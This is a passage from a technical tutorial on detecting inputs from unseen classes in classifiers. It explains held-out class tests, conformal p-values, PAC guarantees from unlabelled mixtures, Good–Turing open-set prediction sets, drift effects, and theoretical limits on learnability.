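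So detectors can be useful even if they measure the wrong thing, but they remain far from reliable. With the best combination, detection rates for the seven types ranged from under 1% to about 90%. The extra detections also came with more false alarms. When Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the classifier alone flagged none of them, but the version with the Mahalanobis score flagged 98%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data reduced this to 8%.

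### How much a sample of classes can show

Suppose a builder holds out 20 classes and the detector misses none of them. "Missed" needs a definition before the test starts, such as a detection rate below 50% at the planned threshold. Let q be the share of all future unseen classes that the detector would miss. If the 20 held-out classes are a random sample from the same population, the chance of missing none of them is

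(1 − q)²⁰.

This chance falls to 5% when q = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139, so the test gives a 95% upper bound of about 14% on the share of classes the detector misses. If the detector missed some of the held-out classes, the corresponding binomial calculation gives a higher bound.

| Classes held out | None missed | One missed | Two missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% | 39% | 51% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% | 28% |
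| 50 | 6% | 9% | 12% |

Bringing the bound below 5% requires testing 59 held-out classes with no misses. Collecting more images per class doesn't help much, because a thousand images of each of 20 classes give more precise detection rates for those classes but still sample only 20 classes.

The condition that held-out and future classes come from the same population matters more than the arithmetic. Builders usually hold out classes that happen to be in the dataset, while future classes arrive for other reasons. Twenty dog breeds are a reasonable sample of dog breeds but provide almost no evidence about birds. If 15 of the 20 held-out classes are far from the training classes and 5 are near, the near ones should be analyzed separately, and no misses among five gives an upper bound of 45% on the miss rate.

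The bound also applies only to the network that was tested. Most builders will want to put the held-out classes back and retrain before deployment, which changes the feature map, so the bound doesn't cover the final network. That network may well be better, since adding 80 training classes improved detection in the CIFAR-100 experiment on the familiarity hypothesis.

### How the test can mislead

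The most common problem is choosing held-out classes that are too easy to detect, because digits and textures are simple to download while classes similar to the training classes take effort to find. A builder can guard against this by choosing the held-out classes from the risk list before looking at any scores. If the detector then catches every class marked high-risk, that is meaningful evidence that it works.

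Tuning on the held-out classes is harder to avoid, because one reason to run the test is to choose a score. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) examines detectors that learn to weight a network's layers from examples of known and unseen images. These detectors are usually tested on new images from the same collection that supplied the unseen examples, so a detector can pass by learning to recognise that collection rather than novelty in general. The reported gains did not carry over to collections the detector had never encountered. On CIFAR-100, a more flexible detector did better on the usual test but worse on new collections.

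The remedy is to split the held-out data by class rather than by image. With 30 held-out classes, a builder can use ten to compare scores and settings and keep the other 20 for one final test. The 14% bound applies only to those 20 classes, and only if the builder changes nothing after seeing the results. Feng and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing the weight of their detector without using any held-out failures. They used the largest weight that did not reduce detection of the familiar kinds of harmful conversation.

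A network can also have seen a held-out class during pretraining, as the comparison of frozen and fine-tuned networks showed. Li and colleagues saw the effect of this across 54 models, some of which had trained on ImageNet-21K before their final training on ImageNet. ImageNet-21K is a larger collection that includes the images in ImageNet-OOD. The models pretrained on it detected ImageNet-OOD images much better than others with nearly the same accuracy.

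## Setting the alarm threshold and bounding its errors

A test with held-out classes shows how a detector behaves at an already chosen threshold. A builder can choose the threshold λ and bound the errors it will cause in use through statistical procedures that rely only on detection scores or labels, without knowing what f has kept.

### Conformal p-values

Conformal p-values bound the false-alarm rate. They require a calibration set of n known-class examples that were not used to train f or fit the score. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses these p-values for detection as follows.

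1. Compute the detection score of every calibration example.
2. Compute the score of the new input, and count the calibration examples that score at least as high.
3. Set p = (1 + count)/(n + 1).
4. Flag the input if p ≤ α, where α is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate.

If 9 of 999 calibration examples are at least as unusual as the new input, then p = (9 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.01. The detector flags the input at α = 0.05 or 0.01 but not at 0.005. This rule is equivalent to a threshold on the score. At α = 0.05, the detector flags exactly the inputs that score above the 50th-highest calibration score.

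By the theorem, if the new input comes from a known class and is exchangeable with the calibration examples, the probability that p ≤ α is at most α. Exchangeable means that all orderings of the n + 1 examples are equally likely, which is true when they are independent draws from one distribution.

To prove this, we pool the new input with the n calibration examples and let k be α(n + 1) rounded down. The new input triggers the alarm when at most k of the pooled scores, including its own, are at least as high as its own. At most k of the n + 1 examples can meet this condition, because all the others that meet it score at least as high as the lowest-scoring one. By exchangeability, each example is equally likely to be the new input, so the probability of an alarm is at most k/(n + 1), which is at most α.

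The proof doesn't depend on the feature map, the number of known classes or the shape of their distributions, but it does need fresh examples. Training examples usually score lower than new ones because f and the score were fitted to them, so a threshold based on them would cause too many false alarms. Near-duplicates are also a problem. A thousand frames from ten videos are not exchangeable with a frame from an eleventh, because frames from one video resemble one another more than they resemble the new frame.

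### The guarantee for one calibration set

The probability in the theorem is an average over calibration sets as well as new inputs. A builder has only one calibration set, and its threshold may give more false alarms than average. Bates and colleagues use a known result that describes this variation. If the scores are continuous and the examples independent, the false-alarm rate follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution across calibration sets, whichever score is used. The table gives the range of rates for the middle 90% of calibration sets.

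| Calibration examples | Actual rate when α = 5% | Actual rate when α = 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99 | 2.0% to 9.0% | 0.05% to 3.0% |
| 999 | 3.9% to 6.2% | 0.5% to 1.6% |
| 9,999 | 4.6% to 5.4% | 0.8% to 1.2% |

With 99 examples and a target of 5%, one calibration set in twenty gives a false-alarm rate above 9%. The distribution of this rate across calibration sets can be used to choose a stricter cutoff. With 999 examples, flagging only inputs with p ≤ 0.039 keeps the rate at or below 5% for at least 95% of calibration sets.

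That correction works for a single cutoff chosen in advance. Bates and colleagues also construct one that holds for all cutoffs at once, so a builder can choose the cutoff after looking at the scores. Each calibration score has an associated probability that a new known-class input would score at least as high. When sorted, these n probabilities behave like n sorted random numbers between 0 and 1, again whatever the score. The builder can therefore compute upper limits b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ that hold for all n sorted probabilities at once with probability 1 − δ, and replace p = i/(n + 1) with bᵢ. With 1,000 calibration examples and δ = 0.1, one version of the correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. These larger p-values make detection somewhat harder.

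The false-alarm rate is also an average over the known classes. A detector with an overall rate of 5% might flag 1% of trucks and 12% of cats. A builder who wants the bound to hold for each class can compute a separate p-value from the calibration examples of each known class, and flag an input only if all these p-values are at most α. This requires enough calibration examples of every class, and it makes alarms rarer.

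### Testing many inputs together

Suppose a batch contains 950 known-class images and 50 dogs, and every dog outscores all 999 calibration examples. Flagging at p ≤ 0.05 catches all the dogs but also about 48 known-class images, so nearly half the alarms are false even though the false-alarm rate among known-class images is only 5%.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of known-class inputs among those flagged. It sorts the m p-values, finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest is at most rα/m, and flags the r inputs with the smallest p-values. In this batch, with α = 0.1, it flags about 55 images, about five of them from known classes.

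The p-values in a batch are dependent because they share a calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new input looks more unusual than it should. Bates and colleagues prove that, despite this form of dependence, the procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below α times the share of known-class inputs in the batch. This guarantee again holds on average over calibration sets.

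The p-value can't fall below 1/(n + 1), which is 0.001 with 999 calibration examples. With 1,000 inputs and α = 0.1, flagging a single input would require p ≤ 0.0001. The procedure therefore flags at least ten inputs or none, so it will miss a lone dog however strange its features are.

Other standard methods fail, including Fisher's test, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values to decide whether a batch contains anything new. The correlation between any two p-values is only 1/(n + 2), but its effect accumulates over the batch. If the batch is three times the size of a large calibration set, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% gives a false alarm 20.5% of the time overall, and at least 71.7% of the time for the worst tenth of calibration sets. Bates and colleagues derive a corrected version of the test.

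### What total collapse does to the detector

Suppose f collapses completely, so that the features of dogs have the same distribution as the features of known-class inputs. A dog's score then has the same distribution as a known-class score, and the argument in the proof also applies to the dog. The detector flags it with probability k/(n + 1), or less if scores tie, which is no better than flagging images at random. At α = 0.01, among 100,000 images of which 100 are dogs, it flags about 999 known images and one dog.

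The guarantee still holds, because it concerns only known-class inputs and the detector flags 1% of those. The builder could not detect the problem from the calibration scores. The detection rate can even be lower than the false-alarm rate. If every dog lands at the centre of the cats, its distance to the class mean is close to zero and the detector never flags it. Under total collapse, all the p-values behave like those of known inputs, so Benjamini–Hochberg at α = 0.1 flags nothing in at least 90% of batches.

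### Estimating the detection rate from unlabelled data

Bounding the detection rate requires some data from unseen classes, but it can be unlabelled. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018; not the Liu of SNGP) uses a mixture of known-class and unseen-class inputs, such as images collected from the system in use. Its motivating example is a classifier for insects in freshwater samples. New samples always contain some species missing from the training data, and biologists may have a reasonable idea of how many.

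Let π be the share of unseen-class inputs in the mixture. At any threshold, let K be the share of known-class inputs flagged, M the share of the mixture flagged and D the detection rate. Then

M = (1 − π)K + πD, so D = (M − (1 − π)K)/π.

Suppose π is 10%, and a threshold flags 14% of the mixture and 5% of known-class data. Of every 1,000 inputs in the mixture, the detector flags 140. About 45 of these are false alarms among the 900 known inputs, so the other 95 must come from the 100 unseen ones. The detection rate is therefore (0.14 − 0.9 × 0.05)/0.1 = 95%.

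The algorithm is:

1. Score n fresh known-class examples and n inputs from the mixture.
2. At every candidate threshold, measure K and M and calculate D.
3. Choose the highest threshold at which the calculated D is at least 1 − q, for example 95%.

Taking the highest such threshold minimizes false alarms. Because D is calculated from two noisy measurements, it can exceed 1 or rise when the threshold rises. Liu and colleagues tried smoothing these irregularities, but that didn't improve the results.

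Their theorem is a PAC guarantee ("probably approximately correct"). With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen threshold detects at least 1 − q − ε of future unseen-class inputs, provided the scores are continuous and

n > ½ ln(2/(1 − √(1 − δ))) · (1/ε)² · ((2 − π)/π)².

The last factor makes the method need many examples, because dividing by π magnifies errors. At π = 10%, an error of one percentage point in M moves the calculated detection rate by ten points, and the same error in K moves it by nine. If the detector happened by chance to flag 13% of the mixture instead of 14%, the calculated detection rate would be 85% instead of 95%. The table shows how many examples the theorem requires in each of the two sets for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05. With q = 0.05, these sample sizes guarantee a detection rate of 90%.

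| Share of unseen classes in the mixture | Examples needed in each set |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 7,900 |
| 20% | 71,000 |
| 10% | 315,000 |
| 1% | 35 million |

These numbers are pessimistic. In simulations with up to 10,000 examples per set, Liu and colleagues found that the bound was fairly loose. The detector generally reached its target when π and n were large, but often fell short when both were small.

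A builder can reduce n by collecting the mixture where unseen classes are common. The threshold remains valid if π differs in deployment, as long as the unseen inputs come from the same distribution.

The theorem doesn't require a good score, but with a bad score, meeting the guarantee causes many false alarms. Under total collapse, D equals K at every threshold, so the algorithm has to flag about 95% of known-class inputs to detect 95% of unseen ones. This is more informative than the conformal procedure, because the builder can see the failure in the false alarms. The follow-up by Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022), *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*, shows how to bound that false-alarm rate from the same data, with a slightly larger sample.

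Experiments on six standard datasets treated some classes as unseen and set a target of 95%. False-alarm rates ranged from 0.06% to 85%, depending on the dataset and π. The false-alarm rate was also high on Tiny ImageNet, with 200 known classes, 800 unseen ones and a softmax score.

### When the assumed share is wrong

The algorithm needs a value for π, and a wrong value matters more than one might expect. Rearranging the formula gives D = K + (M − K)/π. If the builder assumes π' instead, the algorithm calculates

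D' = K + (D − K)·π/π'.

In the best possible case, data is unlimited and the score ranks every unseen input above every known one. In this example, the true share of unseen inputs is 10% and the target is 95%.

| Assumed share | Unseen inputs detected | Known inputs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 48% | 0% |
| 8% | 76% | 0% |
| 10% | 95% | 0% |
| 11% | 100% | 45% |
| 12% | 100% | 70% |
| 20% | 100% | 90% |

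If the assumed share of unseen inputs is too low, the detection rate looks higher than it is, and the algorithm stops at a threshold that misses many of them. If the share is too high, the algorithm looks for more unseen inputs than exist and flags known ones instead. In the 12% row, it looks for 120 unseen inputs per 1,000, finds only 100, and keeps lowering the threshold. Similarly, in experiments by Liu and colleagues, overstating the share by up to one percentage point raised the detection rate by at most 4.7 points but the false-alarm rate by as much as 24.6 points.

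Overstating the share is still the safe error, and the theorem remains valid with π' in place of π, provided that the detector flags the mixture at least as often as known-class data at every threshold. Liu and colleagues call such a detector admissible and expect most reasonable ones to qualify. The condition would fail if dogs landed at the centre of the cats, because they would score lower than most known inputs. D would then be below K and, by the formula for D', overstating π would make the calculated detection rate too high. A builder can look for this by comparing M and K across thresholds.

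The two datasets cannot determine π, the unseen share of the mixture. If the true share is 10%, a share of 20% fits the scores just as well if some ordinary cats are counted as part of the new group. Estimators therefore look for the smallest share that fits. Liu and colleagues compared nine of them, and several gave usable thresholds when there was enough data. However, the smallest share can be too low when the scores of known and unseen inputs overlap. Under total collapse, the mixture looks just like known-class data, so the smallest share that fits is zero.

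Asking experts to label part of the mixture is safer. Suppose they label 1,000 random inputs and find 100 from unseen classes. The 95% upper bound on π is then about 11.7%, and with that value even a perfect score would flag about two-thirds of known-class inputs. But the builder can now measure the detection rate directly on the 100 unseen-class inputs, which leaves little reason to use the unlabelled method. If a threshold fixed beforehand catches 98 of them, a standard binomial calculation shows that the detection rate is at least 94%, with 95% confidence.

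### Which unseen classes the result covers

Both the theorem and the direct measurement assume that future unseen inputs come from the same distribution as those in the mixture. Suppose 90% of the mixture's unseen inputs are ships and 10% are dogs, and the detector catches every ship but only half the dogs. Its detection rate is 95%, and the guarantee is correct, but the rate will fall to 50% if all the unseen inputs next month are dogs.

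The guarantee does not cover classes that never appeared in the mixture. Liu and colleagues say that this kind of guarantee makes no sense against an adversary, who can choose inputs that the detector misses. The guarantee suits settings like the insect survey, where the same missing species appear in sample after sample. The bound from a sample of held-out classes instead concerns the share of future classes that the detector misses.

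### What labels seen once reveal

In some applications new classes keep arriving, and the labelled data gives an estimate of how often. Suppose 60 species appear exactly once in a set of 2,000 labelled photographs of insects. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next photograph shows a new species is then 60/2,000, or 3%.

The reasoning is that any of the 2,000 photographs could have come last. Sixty of them are the only photograph of their species, so each of those would have shown a new species if it had come last. This estimate uses no features, so it works however badly f has collapsed, but it gives only how often new species appear, not which photographs will show them.

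Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, turn the estimate into a p-value. Let M₁ be the number of labels that appear exactly once among n examples. Their feature-blind p-value for the hypothesis that the next label is new is

ψ = (M₁ + 1)/(n + 1),

here 61/2001 = 0.030. It has the opposite meaning to the p-value of Bates and colleagues. A small ψ is evidence that the label is known, so it clears the input instead of flagging it.

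If the n examples and the new one are exchangeable, the probability that the label is new and ψ ≤ u is at most u. Given a pool of all n + 1 labels in which N occur exactly once, the last label is new with probability N/(n + 1), because it is new exactly when it is one of those N. When it is new, ψ also equals N/(n + 1), so a new label can have ψ ≤ u only if the probability of a new label is at most u. Xie and colleagues also prove that no valid p-value computed deterministically from the label counts alone can be smaller.

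The theorem bounds the probability that a label is new and the system rules that out. This is weaker than a bound on the share of new labels missed. In the insect example with u = 0.05, ψ is always below the cutoff, so the system clears every photograph and misses every new species. The theorem still holds because only about 3% of the photographs show new species.

### Adding features

The feature-based version compares the new input's score with those of the examples whose labels occur once:

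ψ = (1 + number of once-seen examples that score no higher than the new input)/(n + 1).

If only 4 of the 60 once-seen species look at least as familiar as the new photograph, then ψ = 5/2001 = 0.0025, and the system rules out a new species at a cutoff of 0.01. If the new photograph looks less familiar than all 60, ψ is 0.030, which is above the cutoff, so the system does not rule out a new species.

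The once-seen examples thus stand in for unseen classes, like held-out classes, except that the builder didn't choose them. For the comparison to be fair, the score must treat them the same way as the new input. Xie and colleagues therefore fit it only to examples whose labels appear at least twice. Likewise, f can be a fixed pretrained network, but fine-tuning it on the labels of the once-seen examples would invalidate the argument.

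A builder can get a bound on missed new labels from the same reasoning by dividing by M₁ + 1 instead of n + 1. The result is an ordinary conformal p-value with the once-seen examples as its calibration set. In the insect example, clearing a photograph only if at most two once-seen examples look at least as familiar misses 3/61 of new species, or 4.9%. The quality of f determines how many known species the system can clear under this rule. Under total collapse it clears only 4.9% of them as well, and flags the rest. With fewer than 19 once-seen labels, it couldn't clear anything at a 5% miss rate. (Xie and colleagues work with the joint probability, so this version is an inference from their argument.)

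### Prediction sets with room for a new label

Xie and colleagues use the p-values to build prediction sets, which are lists of labels meant to contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. An ordinary conformal method can only list labels that appear in its data, so its coverage can't exceed one minus the probability of a new label. In one of their examples, with 100 observations and a 50% chance that the next label is new, sets with a nominal coverage of 90% contain the true label at most half the time.

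To address this, they add a "joker", an entry that stands for every label not yet encountered. The procedure has three error allowances, α_class, α_unseen and α_seen.

1. Build an ordinary conformal prediction set from the known labels, with error rate α_class.
2. Test the hypothesis that the label is new. Leave out the joker if the p-value is at most α_unseen.
3. Test the hypothesis that the label is known. If its p-value is at most α_seen, leave out the known labels.
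4. If both tests reject, the evidence conflicts, so output the known labels and the joker together.

Step 3 combines p-values for the hypotheses that the label has occurred exactly once, exactly twice and so on. Each p-value has a Good–Turing form like the one above.

By the coverage theorem, the set contains the true label, or the joker if the label is new, with probability at least 1 − (α_class + α_unseen + α_seen). It fails only if the ordinary set omits a known true label, the first test wrongly removes the joker, or the second wrongly removes the known labels. Each allowance bounds the probability of one of these errors. With allowances of 7%, 2% and 1%, coverage is at least 90%. Because the bound adds the three allowances, the sets may be larger than necessary.

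Xie and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 2,000 examples and a probability of a new label between zero and one third. As new labels became more common, the ordinary method fell below its 90% target, while theirs still met it. Their method included the joker least often when it used the feature-based p-value. A randomised version of the feature-blind p-value was only slightly better than the original.

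Another experiment used between 2,000 and 6,000 labelled photographs of 2,000 celebrities, with features from FaceNet, a pretrained face-recognition network. The prediction sets met the 80% coverage target at every sample size, whereas the ordinary method fell short when there were few images and many faces were new. The sets were smaller when images with rare labels were used to train the classifier rather than for calibration, with weights to correct for the uneven split.

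These experiments used cross-validation to divide the total error among the three allowances, although the theorem assumes a fixed division. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that this could invalidate the guarantee in theory, but coverage still held in practice. Coverage is also not a detection rate, because a system that always included the joker would never miss a new label but would be useless as an alarm.

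The method suits insect and face recognition better than typical image classification. If a builder collects 5,000 photographs each of cats, trucks and aeroplanes, no label occurs exactly once, so the estimated probability of a new label is zero and ψ is 1/15,001. The estimate is worthless because the builder chose the classes in advance, so the photographs are not exchangeable with the images the system will encounter.

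### When the known classes drift

A conformal threshold's guarantee depends on known-class scores keeping the distribution they had during calibration. Suppose the scores follow a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and the threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. If a new camera raises every score by half a standard deviation, the rate rises to 13%, and a shift of one standard deviation raises it to 26%. The stricter guarantees for a given calibration set fail in the same way. The rate can also change when the score distribution within each class stays the same, for example if cats become more common and the detector flags cats more often than trucks.

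The threshold can be recalibrated on recent inputs, but someone has to check their labels first because they may include unseen classes. If dogs are an unseen class and make up the highest-scoring 2% of the new calibration set, a threshold at α = 0.01 falls in the middle of their scores and misses half of them.

For the mixture method, the effect of drift depends on when it happens. Suppose the known-class data came from last summer and the mixture from this winter, and the detector now flags 8% of known inputs instead of 5%. If it flags 14% of the mixture, the calculation, which uses the old 5%, gives a detection rate of 95%, but the true rate is (0.14 − 0.9 × 0.08)/0.1 = 68%. Collecting both sets over the same period avoids this error. If known-class inputs drift only after the builder has fixed the threshold, the false-alarm rate changes but the detection guarantee still holds, provided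 the unseen inputs stay the same. A new camera, however, would probably change both known and unseen inputs.

The Good–Turing methods need labels and features to stay exchangeable with the past, and Xie and colleagues leave relaxing this assumption to future work. If drift makes all inputs look more unusual, the feature-based test keeps the joker more often, so it misses fewer new labels but becomes less informative. Drift that makes inputs look more familiar has the opposite effect and can break the bound. The feature-blind estimate doesn't respond to either kind of drift. If a change of season raises the share of new insect species from 3% to 15%, ψ stays at 0.030 until someone labels new photographs. With a cutoff of 0.05, the system would keep clearing every photograph and miss new species in 15% of them, three times the rate the bound allows.

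## Judging a claim that an unseen class will be detected

A paper's or supplier's claim that a detector will catch classes for which nobody has data must rest on an assumption about where the new classes lie or what f does to them. The conformal and mixture guarantees do not support such a claim, because they cover only known classes and the unseen classes already present in the collected inputs. To judge the claim, a reader has to find the assumption and decide whether it is plausible.

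### A ceiling on every detector

Let P be the distribution of feature vectors for known-class inputs and Q the distribution for an unseen class. The total variation distance between them is

TV(P, Q) = sup |Q(A) − P(A)|,

where the supremum (the largest value, or the limit of ever larger ones) runs over all regions A of feature space. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

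A detector that reads only the features flags the inputs whose features fall in some region A. Its detection rate is Q(A) and its false-alarm rate is P(A), so

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(P, Q).

This bound holds for every score and every threshold, even if the builder chose them with full knowledge of the unseen class. A detector that uses random numbers is an average over several regions, so the same bound applies.

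The distance between two classes can be smaller in feature space than in input space, but not larger. For any region A of feature space, the set of inputs that f maps into A has the same probability as A under each class. Any difference between the classes in feature space therefore already exists in input space.

If the total variation distance is 0.1, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate can catch at most 15% of the unseen class. More generally, if the distance is t and the false-alarm rate is a, the detection rate is at most the smaller of a + t and 1. The AUROC is therefore at most 1 − (1 − t)²/2, which is 0.595 at t = 0.1.

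| Total variation distance | Highest detection rate at 5% false alarms | Highest AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5% | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 15% | 0.595 |
| 0.3 | 35% | 0.755 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.995 |

The table also gives the minimum distance that a detection claim requires. For 95% detection at 5% false alarms, the features of every class the claim covers must be at least 0.9 away from those of the known classes.

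Measurements give only a lower bound on the distance. If a linear probe catches 60% of a held-out class with a 10% false-alarm rate, the distance is at least 0.5, apart from sampling error. Even if every detector tried so far has failed, the distance may be large, because another detector might succeed.

Total variation distance ignores how far apart the features are. In the length-scale example, dividing the second coordinate by 30 doesn't change the total variation distance, because the division is invertible. A large value therefore makes good detection possible, but a detector based on ordinary distance may perform far worse than the best possible detector.

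### What tests of an opaque map can show

Suppose a builder can run f on any input but knows nothing about how it works inside. They test it on a million images, including many dogs, and all the dogs land far from the known classes. A different map could agree with f on all of those images and still send the next dog exactly onto a cat, so the tests can't rule out that f does the same. Assuming f is continuous doesn't help, because a continuous function can change arbitrarily steeply between two tested points.

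A random sample of dogs can still bound the share of future dogs that the detector will miss, as the labelled part of a mixture did. But the bound doesn't guarantee the result for any particular untested photograph, and it doesn't apply to wolves.

To say something about an individual untested input, the builder needs a limit on how fast f can change. Suppose f has an upper Lipschitz constant L (the L₂ of the bi-Lipschitz condition), so it stretches no distance by more than a factor of L. Suppose also that the features of a tested input x₀ are at least D from those of every training example. If x is within r of x₀, its features are within Lr of f(x₀) and so, by the triangle inequality, at least D − Lr from those of every training example. With D = 3, L = 10 and r = 0.1, that distance is at least 2. A nearest-neighbour detector that doesn't scale features to length 1 and has a threshold of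 1.5 would therefore flag every input within this radius, and the radius could be as large as (3 − 1.5)/10 = 0.15.

The same argument can prove that the detector fails. If a tested dog lands 0.5 from a training example, every input within (1.5 − 0.5)/10 = 0.1 of that dog also stays within the threshold, so the detector misses all of them.

These balls are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If they run from 0 to 1 and a change of distance 0.1 is spread evenly over them, each value changes by about 0.0018, which is less than half of one of the 256 brightness levels. The certificate covers faint noise added to one photograph of a dog but not a photograph of another dog. Covering a region with such balls quickly becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows. A unit square needs at least 32 balls of radius 0.1, and a ten-dimensional unit cube needs at least about four billion.

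L also has to be a true upper bound. Measuring how much f stretches many pairs of inputs gives only a lower estimate of L, because an untested pair may stretch more. A valid bound can be computed from the weights, for instance by multiplying the bounds for each layer, but it is usually loose. The ten residual blocks with c = 0.9 had an upper constant of 613, and with that value an input change of 0.0016 could reduce the feature distance from 3 to 2.

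The score may stretch distances further. For Mahalanobis distance (the square root of the score defined earlier), L must be divided by the smallest standard deviation of the known-class features in any direction. If that standard deviation is 0.1, L = 10 becomes 100, and moving an input by 0.1 could change its Mahalanobis distance by up to 10.

A lower Lipschitz bound would be much more useful, because it would cover every unseen input far from the training data without tests. But the networks that the constrained methods used on images had no such bound.

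### What it means for detection to be learnable

Learning theory studies the problem without assuming a particular network. The question is whether an algorithm that trains only on known classes can be guaranteed to detect unseen ones, given enough data.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed treatment in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (a different Fang from the one behind the kernel PCA scores). They define a domain as a known distribution paired with an unseen one. A domain space is the set of all domains the algorithm must handle, so it expresses the assumptions about the unseen classes. The hypothesis space is the set of detectors the algorithm can choose from, such as those given by all settings of the weights in a given network.

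Risk is the expected loss on a mixture of known and unseen inputs. Detection is learnable under risk if a single algorithm's expected risk approaches that of the best detector in the hypothesis space as the number n of known-class examples grows. The gap must shrink at a rate that holds for every domain under consideration. Learnability under AUC is defined the same way, with the shortfall in AUROC replacing the excess risk.

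The algorithm has no information about what share of future inputs will come from unseen classes, so Fang and colleagues require it to work for every possible share.

### Why detection fails without assumptions

If the domain space contains every possible pair, detection is not learnable under risk unless all the available detectors flag exactly the same inputs. Overlap between the classes is enough to cause this. Suppose 20% of known inputs and 50% of unseen inputs look identical, and all the others are easy to tell apart. Flagging the ambiguous inputs raises false alarms on 20% of known inputs, while accepting them misses half of the unseen ones. If both errors are equally bad, accepting is better when unseen inputs make up less than two-sevenths of the total, and flagging is better above that. The training data contains no unseen inputs, so the right choice can't be determined from it,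 however much there is.

AUROC doesn't depend on that share, but the theorem for AUC is just as negative. It applies whenever two of the available scores rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders. In the earlier example with known inputs centred at 0, the best ranking for unseen inputs centred at 2 reaches an AUROC of 0.92, but it has to be reversed if they are centred at −2. Ranking by distance from 0 gives 0.86 in both cases, and no ranking has a higher average over the two. The algorithm therefore falls at least 0.06 short of the best AUROC in at least one case, however many known examples it has.

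Fang and colleagues then assume that known and unseen inputs never overlap. Detection still isn't learnable if the hypothesis space has a finite VC dimension, includes, for any given input, a detector that flags it, and includes a detector that accepts infinitely many inputs. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the detectors can split into accepted and flagged in every possible way. It is finite for ordinary neural networks of a fixed size. Unlike in standard supervised learning, a finite VC dimension doesn't guarantee learnability here.

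For networks, they prove that some architecture makes detection learnable in this setting exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, since the CIFAR-10 format allows 256^3072, or about 10^7398, possible images. With finitely many inputs, a detector can memorise the training inputs and flag everything else. It catches every input from an unseen class, but it also flags any input from a known class that was missing from training. If the known classes contain N equally likely inputs, getting the false-alarm rate down to 5% takes about 3N training examples. Real images are far less varied than that, but the theorem covers the worst case.

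Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that a lack of overlap is not enough to guarantee reliable detection, even when any detector is allowed and the share α of unseen inputs is known in advance. No rule can guarantee an expected error rate below α(1 − α) for all pairs without overlap. If 10% of inputs are unseen, that limit is 9%, and a system with no detector has an error rate of 10%.

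They also refute a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable if some detector in the hypothesis space makes no errors and the space is small enough for supervised learning. Their counterexample uses detectors that each accept every number from 0 to 1 except one, a family with VC dimension 1.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two kinds of learnability. Detection is uniformly learnable if a number of examples fixed in advance is enough for every allowed pair of distributions. It is non-uniformly learnable if the algorithm always eventually stops with a good detector, but we can't know beforehand how many examples it will need.

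Their no-free-lunch theorem rules out uniform learnability when the assumptions allow too many arrangements of known and unseen classes. For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether each of 1,000 possible inputs belongs to a known or an unseen class. An algorithm that receives 100 random examples of the roughly 500 known-class inputs sees about 91 different ones, because some repeat. It has no way to distinguish the remaining 409 or so from the roughly 500 unseen-class inputs. If it flags enough of these to catch 95% of the unseen-class inputs, it also flags about 95% of the 409, which is 78% of all known-class inputs.

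More examples would solve this particular problem, but a domain space of infinite VC dimension contains arrangements like it with any number of points. Whatever sample size one fixes in advance, some arrangement defeats it. (The theorem also requires the domain space to fix only where the two distributions lie, and to allow any distribution of probability within those regions.)

### Assumptions that make detection possible

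The positive results of Garov and Chaudhuri all restrict how the known and unseen distributions can lie next to each other.

| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | In plain words | Learnable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A gap of more than τ | No unseen input comes within τ of any possible known input | Yes |
| A smooth density for unseen inputs | Unseen inputs become rare close to the known region | Yes |
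| A smooth density for known inputs | Known inputs become rare close to the unseen region | Yes |
| A convex known region | No unseen input lies between known ones | Only in one dimension |
| A convex known region and a density for known inputs | As above, and the known inputs do not pile up on the edge | Yes, but nobody can bound the number of examples in advance |

In the first three rows, one can also bound the number of examples in advance if the known region is limited in size. The builder must know τ, or the constants that define smoothness, before training.

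With a gap of τ, the algorithm accepts every input within τ of a training example and flags the rest, which is the nearest-neighbour score with a threshold of τ. It never misses an input from an unseen class, because the assumption rules out such inputs in the accepted region, and its false alarms disappear as training examples fill the known region. The theorem therefore supports distance-based detectors, but it assumes that the gap exists, which is what a builder needs to know about a learned feature space. If the detector works on features, the gap has to exist after f is applied. A dog from an unseen class whose features land τ/2 from those of a training cat violates the assumption, however different the two animals look.

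Unseen classes can come closer to the known ones if their density is smooth. Suppose the inputs are numbers, the known classes fill the interval from 0 to 1, and the density of the unseen class changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. This density is zero inside the interval, so it is at most 0.1 at a distance of 0.1. At most 1% of the unseen class can then lie within 0.1 of the interval, so a detector can accept inputs in this margin as known and miss little of the unseen class.

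The convexity assumption works well in one dimension, where the algorithm accepts everything between the smallest and largest of the n training examples. A new example from a known class falls outside that range only if it is the new smallest or largest, which happens with probability 2/(n + 1), or 5% for 39 training examples. The assumption can fail completely in two dimensions. If nearly all the known inputs lie on a circle, almost every new one falls outside the polygon spanned by the training examples. Convexity is also implausible for several known classes together, because an unseen class may lie in the gap between them.

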